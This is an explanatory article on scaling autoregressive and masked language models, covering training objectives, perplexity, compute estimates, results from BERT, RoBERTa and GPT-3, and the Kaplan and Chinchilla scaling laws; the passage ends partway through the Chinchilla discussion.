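# Scaling Autoregressive and Masked Language Modelling: Performance, Capabilities and Forecasts

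## The two training objectives and how scale is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on large text collections to predict parts of the text from other parts. In autoregressive (or causal) language modelling, the model predicts each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. OpenAI's GPT models are trained this way. In masked language modelling, the training program hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. Since then, laboratories have trained language models with far more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), text and computation.

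Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, described both kinds of training as task-agnostic. They wrote that developers had scaled them up by many orders of magnitude in computation, model size and training text, and that the models had kept getting more capable. They make this claim as background in the introduction. The paper presents CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with captions, and its experiments do not test the claim about text. The claim is a fair summary of what researchers believed in 2021, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

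"Task-agnostic" means that the training is not designed for any particular use. To build a conventional classifier of film reviews, somebody must first label thousands of reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A language model can be trained without labels because the correct next word is already in the text. The model can then be adapted to a task by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task, which changes the parameters. Prompting puts an instruction, a few worked examples, or both into the input text and leaves the parameters unchanged.

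*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, calls a prompt zero-shot if it has only an instruction, one-shot if it adds a single example, and few-shot if it adds more, typically 10 to 100. The paper also points out that fine-tuned models are task-agnostic only in architecture, because each new task still needs its own dataset, often of thousands of examples or more.

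### Predicting the next token

An autoregressive model gives a probability to a text of n tokens by multiplying n predictions:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts, so the factoring assumes nothing about language. All the error comes from the network's estimates of the individual factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

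log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible over the training text.

For the sentence "my dog is hairy", with one token per word, the model predicts "dog" from "my", then "is" from "my dog", then "hairy" from "my dog is". If the network had access to later tokens, it could copy the answer. GPT models are decoders, which base each prediction only on earlier text, so one pass gives a usable prediction at every position. The same model can generate text without modification by repeatedly picking a next token according to the predicted probabilities and appending it.

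### Restoring hidden tokens

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted a model that uses context from both directions, which matters for work such as finding the answer to a question inside a passage. BERT is an encoder: every position attends to the whole text. Next-token prediction would be trivial for such a network, since the target is in plain view. So BERT's training program hides its targets:

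1. It chooses 15% of the token positions at random.
2. At each chosen position it substitutes a special mask symbol 80% of the time, substitutes a random token 10% of the time, and leaves the original token in place the remaining 10%.
3. The encoder reads the altered text and predicts the original token at each chosen position.
4. The program scores only those predictions and ignores the other 85% of positions.

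Training minimises −Σ log p(xᵢ | altered text), where the sum is over positions i in M, the set of chosen positions.

Suppose the program chooses "hairy" in "my dog is hairy" as the word to predict. The encoder receives "my dog is [MASK]" 80% of the time, something like "my dog is apple" 10% of the time, and the unchanged sentence 10% of the time. The target is "hairy" in every case. If the program chooses "dog" instead, the encoder can use both "my" on the left and "is hairy" on the right, whereas an autoregressive model must predict "dog" from "my" alone.

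The 80/10/10 split exists because the mask symbol never occurs in the texts later used for fine-tuning, so a model trained only on masks would then meet a different kind of input. With the split, any ordinary-looking token might be a prediction target or a random replacement, so the encoder has to maintain a useful representation of every one. The exact recipe matters little. When Devlin and colleagues masked every chosen token instead, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another was 84.3%, against 84.2% with the split. The split did help in a name-finding test that used BERT's internal features without fine-tuning (94.9 against 94.0). The 15% is also a convention. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained models at masking rates from 20% to 50% and found no single best value.

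(BERT also had a second exercise, judging whether one passage really followed another in the source. It is separate from masking.)

The two objectives produce very different numbers of predictions from the same text. A 512-token text gives an autoregressive model about 511 predictions, one for every token after the first. BERT predicts only 15% of the tokens, or about 77, although its encoder still has to process all 512. BERT's training made up some of the difference by going over its 3.3-billion-word corpus about 40 times, so an average token served as a target about six times. The number of predictions also doesn't measure how much a model learns, since a masked prediction draws on more context. Devlin and colleagues report that masked training converged only slightly more slowly than left-to-right training.

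### Loss and perplexity

Both objectives yield the same kind of score, called the loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. It is the average, over all target tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and the probability it assigns to "chocolate" determines the loss for that token. Every other target is scored the same way.

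Suppose a model gives the correct tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and their average, 1.46, is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4.3, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens each time. Giving a correct token a very low probability raises perplexity sharply. Changing only the 0.1 to 0.001 raises it from 4.3 to 20. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (the size of GPT-2's) would have a loss of about 10.8.

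Loss is averaged per token, so it isn't directly comparable between models that use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. For example, two models might give the same 100-word passage the same total probability, whose negative natural logarithm is 300. A model that cuts the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. A model that cuts it into 150 tokens has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by characters or bytes instead of tokens removes this problem.

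Losses on different texts are still hard to compare. Repetitive computer code is easier to predict than poetry, and text that the model saw in training is easier than text it did not. Brown and colleagues left out several standard test sets when they measured GPT-3's perplexity, because much or all of the test text was in its training data. Differences in loss are informative mainly when the test text and the tokenizer stay the same.

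### Probabilities for whole texts

A masked model's loss is also hard to compare with an autoregressive model's because BERT's predictions, unlike autoregressive ones, do not multiply to the probability of the whole text by the chain rule above. The small example below shows why.

Multiplying a masked model's predictions for individual words does not generally give the probability of a text. Suppose a sentence begins "She flew to" and ends with either "Hong Kong" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5. If the last two words are both hidden, a perfect masked model gives "Hong" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first slot, and "Kong" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. The product for the impossible "Hong Angeles" is then 0.25, the same as for "Hong Kong". *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) explains that multiplying the predictions treats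 the hidden words as independent of each other given the visible text. If the words are hidden one at a time instead, "Hong" is nearly certain given "Kong" and vice versa, so the product for "Hong Kong" is close to 1. The product for "Los Angeles" is also close to 1, so the probabilities of the possible texts add up to about 2.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured how much the independence assumption worsens predictions for pairs of hidden words. For adjacent words in one set of 1,000 English sentences, multiplying the smaller BERT model's predictions for the two words gave a perplexity of 74.7. A joint distribution that they built to agree as closely as possible with BERT's one-word-at-a-time predictions lowered the perplexity to 21.6. For words at random positions the gap was smaller, 19.0 against 12.7, as one would expect if neighbouring words depend on each other most. They tested only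 pairs because building the joint distribution is intractable for whole sentences.

A masked model's predictions are also not guaranteed to be consistent with one another. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy example with a two-word text. Multiplying the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first gives the text a probability of 0.01, but starting from the second word gives 0.81. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain how this can happen by counting the numbers needed to specify a distribution. A vocabulary of two words allows four two-word texts, whose probabilities sum to 1, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. Left-to-right prediction supplies three: one for the first word, and one for the second word after each possible first word. Masking one word at a time supplies four, and training does not force the extra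 number to be consistent with the others. Longer texts and larger vocabularies produce vastly more extra numbers.

Young and colleagues found these contradictions in RoBERTa, a better-trained successor to BERT. They tested it on 7,431 sets of word pairs and compared each of its probabilities with the value that its other probabilities implied. The two typically differed by a factor of more than two, in both the larger and smaller versions of the model. Young and colleagues describe their method of building the word pairs as somewhat unprincipled, so the exact factor deserves little weight. An autoregressive model can never contradict itself in this way, even before training, although an untrained model's probabilities are coherent but very inaccurate.

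These limitations are not a serious handicap for BERT's intended use, because a classifier needs good internal representations and does not need the probability of a whole text. They do matter for generating text, and masked diffusion models, which are trained at all masking rates, are an attempt to fix them.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Researchers describe the scale of a training run with three numbers. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The three are tied together by a rule of thumb:

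C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the 6 as follows. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a backward pass that costs about twice as much, another 4N. The total is 6N per token, for D tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

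C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations every second would need about ten years.

| Model | N | D | C ≈ 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 355 million | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

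The figures for BERT come from Brown and colleagues, and those for the two recent open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Trinity Large, come from *UberWeb* (2026). Parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took slightly more compute to train, because it was trained on 120 times as many tokens.

Each of the three numbers hides a convention:

- Kaplan and colleagues leave the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position out of N, because the trends come out cleaner that way. Others count everything. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, *UberWeb* counts the active part. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters in total, and using that figure would multiply its C by about 30.
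- D can mean the size of the dataset or the number of tokens processed. They agree when training goes through the data once, the case for which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) states the 6ND rule. For BERT, with its 40 passes, they are far apart.
- The rule ignores the cost of attending to earlier text, which grows with the length of the input. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula this would add only 1.4% for GPT-3, with its 2,048-token inputs. A network of the same width reading 131,072 tokens at a time would need nearly 90% more.

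The figures used to measure scale can be uncertain even for a model as well known as BERT. Brown and colleagues put its training at 250 billion tokens, but Devlin and colleagues report a million steps of at most about 130,000 tokens each, which gives only about half that total. An error of a factor of two is tolerable when comparing BERT with GPT-3, which differ in scale by a factor of several hundred, but much less so when comparing models of similar scale.

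### Power laws

As N, D or C grows, the loss tends to fall along a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements, and N or D can take the place of C. Subtract the floor and take logarithms of both sides:

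log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C

That is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. A power law therefore appears as a falling straight line on a plot of the loss above the floor against compute, with both axes logarithmic.

Along this line, multiplying the compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. With α = 0.05, about the value that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute (in a version of the formula without a floor), ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute. Whether that counts as steady improvement or steeply diminishing returns depends on what a small drop in loss is worth, which the formula does not measure.

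Researchers usually estimate L∞ from the same measurements as A and α because they cannot observe it directly, and a wrong estimate bends a line that should be straight. The slope can also change from one regime to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first stage, in which a model trains on large text collections and is not aimed at any particular task. This produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. A later stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour. It usually includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, for instance when a program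 confirms that a mathematical answer is right. Developers now post-train one model for general use, whereas BERT's users fine-tuned a separate copy for each task.

Raschka's summary is roughly right: pretraining gives the model knowledge, and post-training lets the model access it. The 6ND rule, when applied to pretraining tokens, leaves out the compute used in post-training. A base model's loss measures next-token prediction before post-training. A released chatbot's exam score reflects both stages, so a better score does not by itself show that pretraining improved.

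## What successive models reported, from BERT and GPT onward

Like a case report in medicine, a paper that introduces a new language model describes one system in detail, including its size, training text and test scores. These papers are the main record of how masked and autoregressive models grew, and a few also contain small experiments.

| Model | Year | N | D | C (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
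| *Masked* | | | | |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 110 million | up to 128 billion | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 340 million | up to 128 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 355 million | 2 trillion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| Megatron-BERT (Nvidia) | 2019 | 3.9 billion | – | – |
| XLM-R XXL (Facebook) | 2021 | 10.7 billion | – | – |
| ModernBERT-large | 2024 | 395 million | 2 trillion | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| *Between the two* | | | | |
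| T5 (Google) | 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| *Autoregressive* | | | | |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 32 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of text | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
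| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | – | – |

Dashes mark missing figures, and some of the other figures are approximate. The BERT rows use Devlin and colleagues' training settings, not Brown and colleagues' higher token count. For GPT-1, Devlin and colleagues report a million steps of 32,000 words, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if each word is counted as one token. Wikipedia's *List of large language models* gives one petaFLOP-day (8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), almost four times as much.

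Newer models are sometimes less well documented than older ones. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, announced K3 in July 2026 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and left the details of its training to a later technical report. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists its successor, K3.1 Pro, at the same total size, with 104 billion parameters active at a time. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both the size and the training tokens of the earlier K2, so its training compute can be estimated. Developers can also release a model's parameters without disclosing how much text they trained it on. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists the training tokens of xAI's 314-billion-parameter Grok-1 as undisclosed.

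The masked models span about two orders of magnitude in parameters, from BERT-Base to XLM-R XXL. The autoregressive models span 4.4 orders, from GPT-1 to K3.1 Pro, or just under three if only active parameters count. The two groups differ more in training compute. Llama 3.1 405B used more than a million times as much as GPT-1, about six orders of magnitude, while the masked models with a compute figure span less than two. The two largest masked models have no compute figure and would probably extend that range.

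T5 has both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a text with stretches missing, and the decoder writes the missing stretches one token at a time, so T5 restores hidden text as BERT does and generates text as GPT does. Each token passes through either the encoder or the decoder, so Brown and colleagues count only half of T5's parameters per token, which makes its compute half of what 6ND would give. They say it was trained on a trillion tokens. Wikipedia lists 34 billion, probably from the shorter runs that T5's developers used to compare designs.

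### BERT's test of model size

Devlin and colleagues trained six masked models with the same procedure and varied the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads (parallel components that each select which other tokens to draw on). They fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, from different random starts, and averaged the accuracy over the five runs. The tasks were to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence from a film review is favourable (SST-2).

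| Layers | Heads | Width | SST-2 (%) | MRPC (%) | MNLI (%) | Perplexity on masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 768 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 5.84 |
| 6 | 3 | 768 | 90.7 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 5.24 |
| 6 | 12 | 768 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 12 | 768 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 3.99 |
| 12 | 16 | 1,024 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 3.54 |
| 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 86.6 | 3.23 |

Every score improves at every step, including one that adds no parameters. The third model differs from the second only in dividing the same width among more attention heads, yet its accuracy on MRPC is 2.6 points higher.

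Researchers already knew that bigger models did better at translation and language modelling, where training text is plentiful. Devlin and colleagues thought they were the first to show convincingly that very large models, if sufficiently pretrained, also help on tasks as small as MRPC, which has only 3,600 labelled training examples. They found it "perhaps surprising" that the gains continued at sizes already large for the time. The biggest comparable network they had found in the literature had 235 million parameters.

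Earlier studies had found mixed results from increasing model size. In one, widening a model from 200 to 600 units helped, but widening it further to 1,000 did not. Those studies fed a pretrained model's fixed features into a new network, which had to learn its own parameters from the labelled examples. Fine-tuning adds very few new parameters, and Devlin and colleagues suggest that this is why tasks with few labelled examples could benefit from a larger model. Their comparison of model sizes does not test that explanation.

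On the separate test sets, the benefit for small tasks was less consistent than Devlin and colleagues' summary implies. Going from BERT-Base to BERT-Large added 8.4 points on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability with 8,500 training examples, and 3.7 points on RTE, a sentence-inference task with 2,500. It added only 0.4 on MRPC and 0.7 on STS-B, a similarity test with 5,700 examples. The gain on MNLI, which has 392,000 examples, was 2.1. BERT-Large's fine-tuning was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so Devlin's team ran it several times and kept the run that did best on the development set, which helped its scores.

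### RoBERTa and an undertrained BERT

Devlin and colleagues had found that BERT-Base gained almost a point on MNLI between its 500,000th and its millionth training step, which suggested that more training might help. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *RoBERTa*, keeping BERT-Large's architecture and masked objective but using larger batches, longer sequences, a larger vocabulary, and new masks each time the model read a text. They also dropped BERT's second training task, judging whether two passages belong together. They then trained the model for longer and on more text.

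| Model | Text | Tokens processed | MNLI (%) | SST-2 (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | up to 0.13 trillion | 86.6 | 93.7 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16 GB | 0.4 trillion | 89.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.4 trillion | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 1.3 trillion | 90.0 | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | 2.1 trillion | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

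(SQuAD 2.0 asks for the answer to a question within a passage, or for a verdict that the passage has no answer. F1 measures the overlap with the correct answer.)

Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". In Devlin and colleagues' size test, tripling BERT's parameters, from Base to Large, had added 2.2 points on MNLI. Better and longer training added 3.6 points without changing the architecture. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting, and Liu and colleagues expected further training to help.

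It is less clear from the experiment which change mattered most. Scores rose most in the first step, which used the same text as BERT, but that run's batch size and step count imply that it processed at least three times as many tokens. The step from 16 to 160 GB increased both the amount and the variety of text, a confound that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They did isolate the effect of the new masks, which changed scores by less than half a point in either direction.

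### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-1, like BERT, needed fine-tuning for each task. Its successor, GPT-2, could attempt tasks from a prompt but did them poorly. Brown and colleagues cite its score of 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, to show how far prompting lagged behind fine-tuning in 2019. They built GPT-3 to test whether scale would close the gap.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them on two sets of factual questions, answered without looking anything up. None of the models was fine-tuned.

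| Parameters | TriviaQA zero-shot | one-shot | few-shot | WebQuestions zero-shot | one-shot | few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 19.6 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 8.2 | 19.0 | 33.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 50.1% on TriviaQA and 37.4% on WebQuestions after fine-tuning. A version with extra pretraining aimed at question answering scored 60.5% and 44.7%. GPT-3, trained with about ten times T5's compute, scored higher than both on TriviaQA and between them on WebQuestions.

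On WebQuestions, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores widens with model size, from 3.7 points to 27.1. Few-shot scores also rise faster than zero-shot scores on average across 42 benchmarks. Brown and colleagues take this as a possible sign that larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt, but they warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure. On TriviaQA, however, the gap grows to 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters and then shrinks to 6.9 at 175 billion, because the largest model does so well without examples.

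The difference may arise because examples often show a model the form of an answer more than the facts. Brown and colleagues suspect that WebQuestions' questions, or the style of its answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. The effect of form is clearer in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be a single word, but worked examples do. They raised the largest model's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points. A single example always did worse than none. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks seen in training.

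Leaked test questions seem to explain little of these scores. A bug had left some test text in the training data, and a search flagged 43% of the LAMBADA examples as possibly leaked. The few-shot score on the remaining examples was 86.0%, almost the same as on the full set. Scores on TriviaQA and WebQuestions also changed little when flagged examples were excluded.

GPT-3 had clear weaknesses, such as doing little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even so, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion among researchers, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came "merely from scaling model and training data size". Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. Developers later built such models and got much better results,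 though by then post-training was also contributing.

### Why masked models stopped growing

Masked encoders stopped growing near ten billion parameters, and the best-documented reason is that they are awkward to prompt. Brown and colleagues say they chose autoregressive models because it is straightforward to sample text from them and to compute the probability of a text. They tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and on open questions by having it write an answer. Multiplying BERT's predictions together doesn't give the probability of a text, and Wikipedia's entry describes the model as "not built to be prompted or generative".

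BERT also needed a separate fine-tuned copy for every task. This took little compute or storage at BERT's size. Devlin and colleagues say that anyone starting from the pretrained model could reproduce any of their results in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a specialised Google processor. Copies for all eleven of their tasks would hold 3.7 billion parameters. Eleven copies of XLM-R XXL would hold 118 billion, and each would still need its own labelled data. One copy of GPT-3 could attempt all the tasks, so its developers could spread the cost of a larger model over many uses. The difference in how people used the models is well documented, but its effect on laboratories' spending is an inference.

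A third explanation is that masked models learn less from each text, since BERT predicts only 15% of the tokens. There is little evidence that this held them back. In Devlin and colleagues' tests, masked training converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right training but led to higher accuracy after fine-tuning almost from the start. The disadvantage might have grown with model size, but that is conjecture.

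Masked models showed little sign of having stopped improving. RoBERTa was still gaining when its training ended. Brown and colleagues conjectured that a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size would be better than GPT-3 at fine-tuned tasks, and they called building one a promising direction. They also suggested that reading only left to right might explain GPT-3's trouble with comparing sentences.

Developers instead made small encoders and trained them for longer. ModernBERT has about as many parameters as RoBERTa and was trained on as many tokens, though it came out five years later. Small encoders suit search and classification, where a system may have to process millions of documents using little compute for each. Masked diffusion models, which can generate text, are a later, separate attempt to scale masked training.

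### Comparing one model with the next

Successive BERT and GPT models differ in too many ways to be read as one long experiment on scale. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT-Base the same size as GPT-1 so that people could compare them, and BERT-Base scored 79.6 against GPT-1's 75.1 on an average of language-understanding tests. But BERT's corpus and training batches were also four times as large, so this was not a fair test of the two training objectives, which would require otherwise matched training.

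XLNet (2019), which used a modified autoregressive objective, scored 89.8% on MNLI, compared with 86.6% for BERT-Large. However, XLNet had trained on nearly ten times as much text, and RoBERTa then reached 90.2% with BERT's masked objective. Most of XLNet's advantage may therefore have come from its data and training rather than its objective.

GPT-3 also differs from GPT-2 in more than size. Besides having 117 times the parameters, it was trained on at least fourteen times as much text, with new filtering and a different attention pattern. Training methods also improve over time. Kimi K2's developers credit their optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) with helping the model learn more from each token, so the same compute may produce a better model in 2025 than it did in 2020.

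Even models trained with similar compute can be hard to compare. RoBERTa and the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 each took roughly 50 petaFLOP-days to train, but RoBERTa was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens, and the GPT-3 version had more than seven times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, while Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3, so the published scores don't show whether the extra tokens or the extra parameters were the better use of compute.

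BERT's six sizes and GPT-3's eight are better evidence about scale, because the models within each series trained on the same data. But their developers held the amount of training fixed as the models grew, so neither series can show whether using the extra compute to train on more text would have improved the models more. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments later tested this.

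## Experiments that vary model size, data and compute

Training many models by one method and changing only their size, the amount of text or the compute shows the effect of scale more clearly than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. Because the researchers set these quantities themselves, they can attribute differences in loss to them, at least for that method and that text. The practical purpose is to plan a training run that a laboratory can afford only once. The laboratory trains hundreds of cheap models, fits a formula to their losses, and uses the formula to design the expensive run.

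Scaling experiments predate GPT-3. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error fell along power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) then modelled the joint effect of model size and dataset size on error.

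### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained decoders on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings (the parameters that encode vocabulary and position). The datasets ranged from 22 million tokens to nearly the whole collection. Three formulas fitted the losses:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

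L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in petaFLOP-days

Each formula holds when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16%, and ten times the text cuts it by 20%. Ten times the compute cuts it by only 11%, because the extra compute is split between a larger model and more text. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

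The compute exponent of 0.050 is an adjusted figure. Kaplan and colleagues trained with batches of about 524,000 tokens, which uses more compute than necessary while a model's loss is still high. This made small runs look less efficient than they could have been, so the raw measurements gave a steeper exponent of 0.057. They then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, and fitted the exponent of 0.050 to those estimates.

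A model's shape mattered much less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss, and a model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. Architecture did matter, since LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the decoders did but predicted later ones less well.

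The loss on Wikipedia, books and general web pages also fell, almost in parallel with the loss on WebText2. This is good evidence that the power law is not specific to one test set, though every model was trained on the same text.

Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and text. They found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd next to the exponents for loss, where text has the larger one. The explanation is that larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text to reach a given loss.

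By the same calculations, it was most efficient to stop training early, with the loss still about 10% above the level where it would settle. Compared with training to within 2% of that level, stopping early reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large but 65% less compute. The paper concludes that "big models may be more important than big data". Developers followed this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but neither was trained on more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

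### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a very different conclusion about how to spend compute. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size for a given budget in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50.
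- **IsoFLOP sweep.** They fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the losses for each budget form a valley: a model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has read enough text. The lowest points grew as C^0.49.
- **Fitted formula.** They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs and calculated the best size from it. This gave C^0.46.

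All three exponents are close to one half, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large. The best ratio estimated from the training curves is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

The fitted formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

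The best split of a budget follows from the formula and the rule C = 6ND:

1. Replace D with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown: L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.
2. Differentiate with respect to N, set the result to zero and multiply by N. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. Solve for N and D: N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

At fixed compute, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less text. This shrinks the size term by about α per cent and raises the data term by about β per cent. Under the condition in step 2, which holds at the best split, the decrease in one term equals the increase in the other. If α and β are equal, the best N and D both grow as the square root of C.

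Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it has a size term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from having too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Shrinking the model adds 0.03 to the loss, but the extra text removes 0.09.

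(By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla took about 17% more compute than Gopher, although Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. If Gopher had used that much more compute to read extra text, its predicted loss would have fallen by only about 0.01.)

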